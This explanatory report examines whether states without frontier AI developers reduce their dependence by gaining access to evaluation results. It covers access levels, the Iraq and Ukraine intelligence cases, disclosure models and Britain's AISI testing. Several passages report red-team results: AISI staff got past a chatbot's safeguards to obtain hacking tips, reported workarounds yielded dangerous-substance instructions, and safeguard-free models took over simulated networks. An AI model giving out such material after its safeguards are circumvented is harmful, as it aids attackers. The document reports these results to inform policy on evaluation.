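# Whether non-leading states gain from direct access to frontier AI evaluation results

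## What access to evaluation results means, and how to tell whether it reduces dependence

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. *Capability club*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), places about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity in these two countries. It counts 73 cutting-edge models from them in 2024 and 13 from the rest of the world. A non-leading state is one that hosts no developer of frontier models, which in practice means every state except these two.

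Deciding which states count as non-leading takes some judgement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses computing power. It counts a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer only if a company headquartered there has trained a model using at least 10²⁶ computational operations, the threshold in a Californian statute. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated computing power falls below that threshold, so France and Canada count as non-leading. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) makes the same division more bluntly, between "producer states" and "dependent states".

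Non-leading states have little say in how companies build these models, but the models still reach them as products and as tools for attackers. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted cyberattacks recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. A government that knows before release what a new model can do has time to patch its systems and warn its banks and hospitals, whereas it may otherwise find out only after an attack has done damage.

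A government can learn about a model from the developer's announcements, from great-power intelligence or from evaluation results. Great-power intelligence means assessments that a leading state's agencies make and choose to pass on, usually without the underlying evidence. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Access to evaluation results can reduce a state's dependence on outsiders or only shift it to different ones, depending on what the state receives and who can take it away.

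### What an evaluation yields

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a useful example on 1 December 2026. Its Zero Energy test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for measuring a model's hacking ability. The network imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Each model started on a machine with a network connection but no login for the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers.

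Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

A written report gives the test conditions, which in this case change the meaning of the score considerably. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the network, but no human team was watching it. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Other conditions may have lowered the score. The models might have done better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide, and AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations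 to revisit their risk assessments, but warned them not to treat the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened network.

The run records behind the report log what a model tried at each step and what came back. They settle questions that summaries leave open. For instance, The Jakarta Post gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, while Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours. These could both be correct if the shorter time is from one fast run. More importantly, an outside expert with the records could work out how much the faulty router helped the models.

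The fullest form of access lets a state repeat the test or run a different one. AISI's Zero Energy range has no cloud services, which AISI called unusual for a modern organisation. A government whose ministries run on cloud services would learn more from a range that resembled its own network, and no amount of documentation about AISI's range can substitute for that.

### Kinds and levels of access

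Three kinds of access are easily confused. Access to results means receiving some of the findings from a test. Testing access is permission to run one's own evaluations on a model, often before release and with safeguards off. Use access is permission to use a model for ordinary work, such as finding flaws in one's own software. Two British government pilots used frontier AI this way and identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

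A state can have one of these kinds of access without the others. Anyone who read the news in December 2026 had the headline result of Zero Energy, without any right to test or use the models. Permission to use a model allows some testing, but the testing is poor because a commercial product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits can leave a tester with too few runs to draw a firm conclusion.

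Use access also provides the clearest recent example of how suddenly access can end. In 2026, the American developer Anthropic extended its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026). The order came without notice on the evening of Friday 12 June, covered both Mythos and a more widely available model, Fable, and set no date for restoring access. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. African governments read about it in Monday's news, according to the Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled*. The US government lifted the suspension on 1 July.

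*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of testing access, based on how far evaluators can get into the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. Each level includes what the level below it provides. The paper proposes these levels partly to specify what counts as the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

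| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Query it and read its outputs and written reasoning, with safety filters on or off, including versions without safety training | Retrain it on custom data, adjust how it selects words, and see the probabilities behind its outputs | Read and alter its internal states, and retrain it towards goals of the evaluator's choosing |
| The developer's own test results | Assertions about what internal tests found | Detailed description of the methods behind reported results | Full internal reports and transcripts |
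| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access matters mainly because it can reduce false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous capability that the model has. An evaluator at AL1 can only question the model and read its answers, and there are far too many possible questions to cover. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions would need many thousands of attempts to see it even once, whereas one who can read the model's output probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly. An evaluator who can retrain the model can also draw out abilities that ordinary prompts leave hidden. But deeper access also worries developers, because an evaluator could leak more or reconstruct more of the model's design.

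In practice, evaluators have often had less access than the lowest level describes. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026 they also found that no frontier developer had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. In November OpenAI agreed to give four private evaluators more access, which can include training data, source code and versions of a model from partway through its training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A state that runs no tests of its own can still use the table's middle row, which ranges from bare assurances to full transcripts, to find its level of access.

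States' access differs in its basis as well as its depth. Access is discretionary when the company or government that grants it can withdraw it at will. AISI has discretionary access to models, which it tests before release under voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share their models. Asked in October 2026 about access to American systems, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about whether its access would last (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

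A state has guaranteed access when a law, treaty or contract entitles it to access and whoever refuses faces consequences. Others use the term more loosely. ECFR urges middle powers to seek "guaranteed access" to frontier models, by which it means being able to use them. One of the two paths it describes is a special relationship with Washington or Beijing, which it warns either could exploit for coercion. Access promised through such a relationship would count here as discretionary, because the promise could be broken with few consequences.

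Shared access is access that several states hold together, through joint testing or pooled results. It may still depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. If five institutes pool their results from testing models that companies lend them, all five stop getting new results when the companies stop lending.

### Five questions for every case

Dependence is the degree to which another party can leave a state uninformed, misinformed or unable to act. One can look for it in a particular arrangement by asking five questions.

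1. *Who can stop the flow?* A company can refuse access, and so can a government with legal power over the company. These are different risks, because the company may want to continue and have no choice. Anthropic disputed the reasons for the June order and obeyed it all the same.

2. *Can the state check what it is told?* OpenAI once gave METR, a private evaluator, an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could repeat that assurance but had no means of confirming it. Transcripts let a state look for mistakes, and testing access lets it run the test again, provided the developer keeps the same version of the model available.

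3. *Does it arrive in time?* Results that come after release may come after the first attacks. Haste has its own cost, since evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. Results also age quickly. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

4. *Can the state act on it?* Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on what it found. A state can still strengthen its own networks without any power over the developer. But the best tool for finding the holes may be a frontier model, in which case acting on a result requires use access as well.

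5. *Can it get the same elsewhere?* The substitute might be another institute's tests of the same model, or a copy that anyone can run because the developer has published its trained parameters (an open-weight model). Tests of a rival company's model are a weaker substitute, because they give only indirect evidence about the one in question.

### Reduced and shifted dependence

A state has reduced its dependence when no single outside party can harm it as much as before by withholding or slanting information. If it now relies on a different party with just as much power over it, it has only shifted its dependence. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) makes the related point that middle powers' choices in military AI lead to different degrees of dependency, but none eliminates it.

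A government can also become better informed without becoming less dependent. It may learn a great deal from early testing and build its cyber defences around the warnings, which would give the supplier more leverage over it.

A state can reduce its risk of having no information about new models by adding a second source, provided the two sources don't tend to fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each source fails to deliver 20% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail at once is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4%, so adding the second source cuts the risk of having no information from 20% to 4%.

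Now suppose both sources are companies in one country, whose government cuts off both 15% of the time. Each source still fails 20% of the time overall, but most of those failures now coincide. In the remaining 85% of cases, each company fails independently with a probability of 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or about 6%. The chance that both fail is therefore 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06², or about 15%. Adding the second source lowers the risk from 20% to about 15%, and adding a third company in the same country would barely lower it further.

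Pairing one of the original companies with a source outside that government's reach would reduce the risk of knowing nothing to 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%, even if that source failed half the time. On these numbers, an independent source could fail about three-quarters of the time and still reduce the risk as much as the second company does. A state might therefore do better to invest in a mediocre source under separate control than in another excellent one under the same control.

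The 15% figure doesn't show which risks a second company reduces. A second company protects the state if the first one fails, but not if the government acts, because the state then has no more access to results than it would with one source. By the definition above, its dependence on that government has not fallen.

This situation is plausible. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that in September 2026 the Trump administration asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. In a parallel case that Gupta describes, the commercial satellite firm Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request. A government that bought those images to check American accounts of the war would have lost access to them when it wanted to make that check.

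The arithmetic does not account for shading, in which a source provides results but makes them misleading. If a state has two independent sources, it can at least see from a disagreement between them that something is wrong. If one government shapes both, the sources agree, and the state can mistake this for confirmation.

### Control of a hub

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), gives the standard account of why so many sources of information end up under the same control. They argue that global networks grow lopsided without anyone planning it. Newcomers prefer to connect where many others already have, because that is cheaper and more useful, so a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic. SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks exchange payment messages, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions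 in more than 200 countries, and a bank that wanted to avoid it had almost no alternative.

Businesses build such hubs for efficiency, but a state with power over a hub can use it to cut others off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people at the centre can observe everyone else. To do either, a state needs physical or legal control over the hub, as well as domestic laws and agencies that let it use that control; location alone is not enough. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies could do both with financial messaging as long as they agreed. With the internet, they say, the United States could collect information but lacked the domestic laws and agencies to cut other countries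 off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the idea by the bargaining advantage a state gains from such a position, even if it never carries out the threat.

Woodward and Rogoyski apply this to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. In their view, the June 2026 order was a chokepoint closing, and it showed that the United States also had the domestic legal means, in export-control law that Congress passed in 2018. Testing access fits the same pattern, because a state that runs its tests on a developer's servers needs the developer's permission each time. By the same reasoning, the state would also reveal its test questions to the developer, and perhaps to the developer's government. The attacks a state tests for are a fair guide to where it feels weak.

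The theory is disputed. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work Farrell and Newman set out to correct, expected networks to have several hubs and to become more even over time. Farrell and Newman also exempt ordinary commodities with many suppliers from their theory. How closely AI models resemble commodities depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. When the gap is small, controlling the best systems gives a government less bargaining power.

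States can also reduce their dependence by building their own systems, though this is expensive. The United States degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that this possibility was enough to lead American allies in Europe to build Galileo, and Russia and China to build their own equivalents, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The comparison works better for using AI than for knowing what it can do. Galileo can replace GPS because both provide a position, and a European frontier model could similarly do a European ministry's work. But testing the European model would give only indirect evidence of what an unreleased American model can do. For direct evidence, someone needs access to the American model itself.

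## Relying on a great power's intelligence: Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2025

A state that cannot test an American or Chinese model can still ask a friendly government about it. American intelligence agencies tell allies about missiles, terrorists and troop movements, and they could tell them about AI models too. No public record shows them briefing an ally on what a particular frontier model can do. They may do so in secret, as with most intelligence sharing, so the best guide to what an ally could expect is how they have shared intelligence on other subjects.

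American allies rely heavily on its intelligence. Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, interviewed more than 35 American and allied officials and experts. He cites a 2017 report that the United States provided 90% of the intelligence shared with Australia in the Five Eyes, an alliance that also includes Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to a 2016 study, 85% of South Korea's imagery and intercepted signals on North Korea came from the United States.

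### Iraq: American claims and inspectors' findings

In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to give up its weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors returned that month after a four-year absence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for nuclear weapons work, and a UN commission under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix looked for chemical weapons, biological weapons and banned missiles.

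The United States maintained that Iraq still had such weapons. On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Council satellite photographs, played intercepted conversations and described mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying partly on defectors' accounts. Other members could look at the photographs but could not question the defectors.

The Council's ten elected members especially needed an independent account because they have no veto and few have intelligence services with global reach. The permanent members were also negotiating without them. At an open debate in 2002, South Africa's representative complained that elected members had been left out of consultations on a possible Iraq resolution, according to *'Grave Consequences' of Military Action Foreshadowed in Day-Long Debate*.

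On 7 March 2003, Blix and the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council what they had found when they checked the main claims. The record of the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003) gives their methods as well as their conclusions.

| Claim | How inspectors checked it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger | Compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with letters from Niger's government | The documents were "not authentic" |
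| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium | Studied designs, purchase records and committee minutes, and interviewed staff | The tubes were probably for rockets |
| Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories | Inspected several sites | They saw food-testing laboratories and seed-processing equipment, and no evidence of banned work |
| Iraq was hiding weapons work underground | Examined buildings and used ground-penetrating radar at several places | They had found no such chemical or biological facilities |

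The Irish Times' *US, British claims relied on fake documents, ElBaradei tells UN* reported that the Niger claim was an important part of the American and British case. The IAEA could expose the forgery because governments had given it the actual documents. If they had passed on only their conclusion that Iraq was seeking uranium, the IAEA would have had no signatures to compare.

Powell replied that the real question was whether Iraq's leaders had decided to disarm, which no number of inspections could answer. He also recalled that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding, wrongly, that Iraq had no nuclear programme. This was a reasonable objection, because inspectors can miss things. On the tubes, he cited new information that most of his audience had no way to check. It came from a European country he did not name, whose experts thought Iraq's specifications were too exacting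 for rockets.

Some of the inspectors' evidence counted against Iraq. Blix's commission had compiled 167 pages of unresolved questions about Iraq's weapons, and Powell called them a "damning record" of Iraqi deceit. Chile's foreign minister, Soledad Alvear, concluded from the inspectors' reports that Iraq's cooperation was inadequate, and Mexico's foreign minister, Luis Ernesto Derbez, used them to criticise that cooperation as unwilling.

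Yet neither endorsed a war. Chile wanted rigorous inspections to continue up to a deadline, and Mexico wanted firmer pressure by peaceful means. Neither minister mentioned the forged documents. The inspectors probably helped the ministers mainly by letting them agree with Washington about Iraq's behaviour but disagree about what to do about it, without having to take a position on secret intelligence.

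It is hard to say how much the findings influenced either government. Chilean public opinion was overwhelmingly against a rush to war, according to the Scoop commentary *Lagos Humiliates Chile Over Iraq Vote*. Chile also wanted a trade agreement with Washington. Democracy Now! lists Chile and Mexico among six undecided Council members that the United States pressed for support. It cites an account by Heraldo Muñoz, who became Chile's UN ambassador in June 2003, that the United States threatened reprisals against governments that withheld support. The sponsors withdrew their resolution authorising force because they lacked the votes.

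In January 2003, ElBaradei said the IAEA could give credible assurance about Iraq's nuclear programme within a few months if Iraq cooperated, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003). On 7 March, Blix estimated that his remaining tasks would take months. The IAEA's inspectors left on 17 March, having found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, according to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*. The United States and its allies invaded anyway on 20 March.

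In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. The group found no militarily significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

The elected members therefore had better information than American intelligence alone would have given them, and they could check some of it. They used it to withhold the Council's approval, but they could not stop the United States from invading and thereby ending the inspections. Australia joined the war, and according to Byman, some Australian analysts cite its reliance on incorrect American intelligence as a sign of lost autonomy.

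### Ukraine: a week without American intelligence

Ukraine had a different problem in March 2025, when the intelligence it relied on stopped arriving. President Trump and President Zelensky had quarrelled publicly in the Oval Office, and Washington had suspended military aid. On 5 March, the CIA director confirmed that the United States had also frozen intelligence sharing, according to AFP (2025).

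The next day, Ukrainian forces lost access to images from the American satellite company Maxar (Haworth, Pshemyskiy and colleagues, 2025, *Ukrainian forces lose access to Maxar satellite imagery via the US*). Intelligence sharing resumed on 11 March, after Ukraine agreed to a 30-day ceasefire. In an interview for the Belfer Center's *U.S.-Ukraine Intelligence Sharing*, the historian Calder Walton described the pause as a key part of a successful effort to push Ukraine into negotiations.

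The US government bought Maxar's images and gave Ukraine access to them, so it could withdraw that access even though Ukraine had no dispute with Maxar. Maxar said it continued to serve its other customers. The company looked like a commercial source, and therefore separate from the American agencies, but Ukraine lost the images within a day of losing the agencies' intelligence. The calculation in the first section described this danger of relying on two sources that one government controls.

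Sources disagree about how much Ukraine lost. The pause affected information used to warn of Russian missile and drone strikes, according to New York Times reporting cited in Meduza's *U.S. pause on intelligence sharing with Ukraine affects info* (2025). Ukrainian troops also had to use their own drones to find targets for American-made HIMARS rockets, according to the Kyiv Independent's *What Trump's intelligence sharing pause cost Ukraine*. But Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military operations hampered as US cuts critical intelligence sharing* reported that American officials said they were not withholding anything that could help Ukraine defend itself.

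Ukraine still had its drones, its radio intercepts, two satellites of its own and one from Germany, and SpaceX's Starlink kept its forces connected. France also helped. But Maxar could photograph important places every three to four hours, which few others could match. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) counted 263 American military satellites against 44 European ones, and noted that European countries operate theirs separately.

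Some of Europe's intelligence also comes from the United States. CSIS's *Can Ukraine Fight Without U.S. Aid?* raises the question of whether Washington would let European governments pass American intelligence on to Ukraine. If it refused, Ukraine would lose some of the intelligence it gets from Europe as well as what it gets directly from the United States. France's defence minister said during the pause that the intelligence France gave Ukraine did not depend on Washington, which made it a more valuable backup than its size suggested.

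Ukraine had begun to diversify its intelligence sources before the pause. It signed an agreement for French satellite images in February 2025, according to *FT: Europe mobilizes intelligence agencies to fill gap* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Japan later began to share radar images, the first time it had given a foreign country such sensitive material.

In January 2026, President Macron claimed that France now provided two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. A month earlier, Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, had said that Ukraine still depended critically on Washington for satellite images and warnings of ballistic missile launches. John Irish (2026) reported both claims for Reuters in *Macron says France now providing two thirds of intelligence to Ukraine* and found no sign that Washington had drastically cut its supply.

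Both could be right, because a country might receive most of its reports from France and still rely on the United States alone for warnings of incoming missiles. The share of reports a supplier provides is therefore a poor measure of dependence. A better measure is how much harm the supplier could do by stopping and how long it would take to replace. To meet Ukraine's needs, Europe may only have to surpass Russia's intelligence. Carlo Masala, a political scientist in Munich, told the Financial Times that this would take only three or four years, while matching American intelligence would take 15 or more.

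### Why an interested source can convey so little

Even when a state keeps receiving intelligence, it has to decide how much to trust it. Byman writes that some allies worry the United States shares only what supports its own policies. Some South Koreans claim the United States knowingly gave them false information that North Korea had sold nuclear material to Libya. South Korea has few satellites of its own, so it struggles to challenge what Washington tells it.

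The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows the facts and a receiver decides what to do. The sender can claim anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check whether it is true. Both know how far their interests differ.

In the standard example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, such as a measure of how dangerous a new weapon is, and every value is equally likely. The receiver wants its response to equal that number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, the bias *b*.

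If the receiver believed exact numbers, the sender would add *b* to each one. The receiver would learn to subtract it, the sender would add more, and the numbers would become meaningless. The sender can still credibly say which of a few broad ranges the danger falls into, because claiming a higher range would provoke a bigger response than even the sender wants.

Suppose the bias is 0.2 and the sender can say either "low", meaning below 0.1, or "high", meaning from 0.1 to 1. The receiver responds with the middle of the range, which is 0.05 or 0.55. If the danger is 0.1, the sender wants a response of 0.3, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between them. The sender prefers to say "low" when the danger is below 0.1 and "high" when the danger is above 0.1, so it has no reason to lie.

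In general, each range is 4*b* wider than the one below it, and *N* ranges are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The receiver's error variance, the average squared gap between its response and the true danger, is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3. The table shows the most informative outcome for each bias.

| Sender's bias | Ranges it can credibly report | Error variance | Reduction compared with no message |
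|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | None narrower than 0–1 | 0.083 | None |

A close ally with nearly the same interests can therefore be a very good source, which fits the long success of the Five Eyes. But it may be reliable on one subject and not another. The United States and Britain both want to stop criminals from attacking hospitals with AI, while their interests may differ more over whether British ministries should buy American models.

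The ranges are also narrowest when the sender's message goes against its own interest. A source that wants to alarm the receiver gives precise reassurances and vague warnings. A government that wants allies to buy its companies' models has the opposite bias, so its warnings about those models should be more informative than its reassurances. If it also wants allies to avoid a rival country's models, they should be more sceptical of its warnings about those.

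Real intelligence sharing differs from Crawford and Sobel's model in two ways. The sender in the model knows the truth, whereas American agencies were wrong about Iraq, and even an honest government would have passed on their mistakes. Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so a sender that misleads its allies risks losing their trust. MITRE's *Radical Transparency* (2024) argues that the intelligence failures over Iraq shattered partners' trust, and that decades of vague American statements without supporting data failed to rebuild it. Concern for their reputation gives governments a reason to be accurate, but the loss of trust came too late to help anyone who had believed the claims of 2003.

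### Evidence that the receiver can check

When a receiver can check a sender's evidence, the sender can still withhold it but cannot safely falsify it. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that this can force even a reluctant sender to reveal everything.

Suppose each AI developer has a safety score between 0 and 1, with 1 the safest, and a foreign government can verify any score it receives. If a developer doesn't publish its score, the government has to guess. A developer with a score of 0.9 will publish, because otherwise the government would group it with less safe developers. Once the best scores are public, silence implies a lower score, so developers with 0.8 have the same reason to publish. This continues down the scale until only a developer with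 a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing, so the government can infer that a silent developer has the worst possible score.

The argument fails if the developer might have no score at all, because a developer with a bad result can then stay silent and pass for one that never ran the test. Ronald Dye made this point in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If *p* is the probability that no result exists, developers will hide any score below √*p*/(1 + √*p*).

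If there is a 25% chance that a developer has no result, developers hide the worst third of scores. Half of all developers then say nothing, and half of those are hiding a bad result. The government can only assign every silent developer the group's average score, 0.33, even if one of them scored 0.05. If the chance falls to 1%, developers can hide only scores below about 0.09.

Iraq shows how badly a government can go wrong when it takes missing records as a sign that a country still has weapons. Blix told the Council that since Iraq could name the people who had destroyed its weapons in 1991, it surely still had records of the quantities. Powell said that an Iraq willing to disarm would have given inspectors thousands of pages of answers. But Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpiles and could not fully document their destruction.

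Intelligence sharing has the same weakness, because an ally rarely knows what an agency has collected. When North Korean commandos landed in South Korea from a submarine in 1996, Washington withheld detailed intelligence from Seoul to avoid escalation, according to South Korean reports that Byman cites. An ally that receives nothing cannot tell whether the agency has no intelligence or is withholding it.

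A state with guaranteed access to evaluations can learn something even when a developer withholds the results. If the law requires the developer to run certain tests before release and give the state the results, the state knows that results should exist and can treat a missing report as a warning. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer may have innocent reasons for not sharing, such as a shortage of staff or an order from its own government. A guarantee adds consequences for refusing, so a developer with good results has less reason to refuse.

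By the same reasoning, a state could benefit from the right to see a complete list of the tests a developer has run, even if it has no right to see every result. Without that list, the developer could run ten tests and report only the three that went well, and the state would not know about the other seven.

These benefits depend on the state being able to check what it receives. A developer can still mislead a state that lacks the expertise to read transcripts or notice a badly designed test. Sharing can also do harm. A transcript might contain instructions for making a weapon, for instance, so even a developer with a good score may have an honest reason to withhold it. The more common such reasons are, the less a state can infer from a developer's decision not to share.

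### What only intelligence can show

An evaluation shows what a model can do, but only if someone submits it for testing. It cannot reveal a secret military model or one that a company has trained without telling anyone. It also cannot show whether a hostile government plans to use a model in an attack.

*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) describes how the United States learned of Russia's plans in the months before the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine and made them public, hoping to deter or at least disrupt the attack. The disclosure did not deter Russia. But some countries sent weapons because of the warning, and Ukraine moved some equipment out of range of Russian strikes, according to *Intelligence sharing by the US and its allies has saved lives* (Burrows and Klepper, 2025).

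Anyone with satellite images could see Russian troops gathering, but could not tell from the images alone whether they would attack. Some allies doubted the American warning because of Iraq. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson quoted by RUSI (2025), a London defence institute, said that American intelligence, combined with information from other partners, enabled the alliance to raise the alert. Independent sources helped allies believe the American warning, which was correct.

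Smaller states also have some bargaining power in intelligence sharing, because they have things to trade. Australia covers its own region so thoroughly that the United States does not duplicate the work, and Estonia's intelligence service has many Russian speakers, according to Byman. Most states have no AI evaluation team whose work developers or American agencies need, but a state that built one could gain similar leverage.

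Few states receive the best intelligence. Byman found that larger groups tend to share broad reports with little detail, because each member worries that the others will leak. American officials also often mark documents as unsuitable for foreigners even when they contain nothing very sensitive. A briefing for dozens of governments on a frontier model would probably be vaguer than one for Britain or Australia.

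Intelligence can also make direct testing more effective. In Iraq, the inspectors used pictures from American and French surveillance aircraft and needed governments to tell them where to look. Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. AI evaluators could likewise benefit from a tip that a company was running a stronger model than the one it had submitted.

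## Britain's early access to American models, and its interruption in 2026

As a member of the Five Eyes, Britain can ask the US government what American AI models can do, and since 2023 it has also tested them itself. In 2026 it lost part of its access to the models, then regained at least some of what it had lost. Its case shows both what direct testing adds and how easily a state can lose the access it needs for testing.

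### Voluntary agreements

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023. Earlier that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him that progress was surprising even to them, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By May 2026, AISI had about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding, while its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million that year. The British sum may cover several years, but AISI was still much larger.

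Under voluntary agreements, a developer lends AISI a model before release. The developer gets skilled testing, and the British government gets an early look at the model. AISI's staff measure what the model can do, try to get past its safeguards and tell the developer what they find. The developer then tries to fix the problems and reports back. One AISI team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips from it.

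These relationships have deepened. Anthropic and OpenAI both described voluntary work with AISI and CAISI in October 2025 (Whittaker, *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*). AISI announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind that December and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 (AI Security Institute, *Updates on AISI's work*).

But a developer can stop cooperating whenever it likes, because AISI has no legal power to demand a model. The New York Times reported that developers also do not tell AISI how they train their best systems. AISI cannot stop a release either. In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords claimed that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. Some of these workarounds could reportedly let users extract instructions for making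 dangerous substances.

The peer wanted Parliament to give AISI the power to delay or prevent such launches. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Hansard's official record of the debate, the minister did not dispute the account but replied that existing regulators were best placed to manage the risks in their own sectors.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

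The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One requires a model to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model had completed an expert-level task of this kind before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level.

The second kind, a cyber range, tests whether a model can combine such skills. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

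An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so three successes in ten is a more serious result than it may sound. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. The observed success rate doubled in a month, but if the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would split their nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

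Better evidence of improvement came from "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first version never did.

AISI concluded from its April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. It could not say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the test ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also capped how much computation each attempt could use, and the model's performance was still improving when it reached the cap.

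Two days after AISI published, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote to British business leaders. Their *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) reported AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the new rate, capabilities would grow eightfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the old one.

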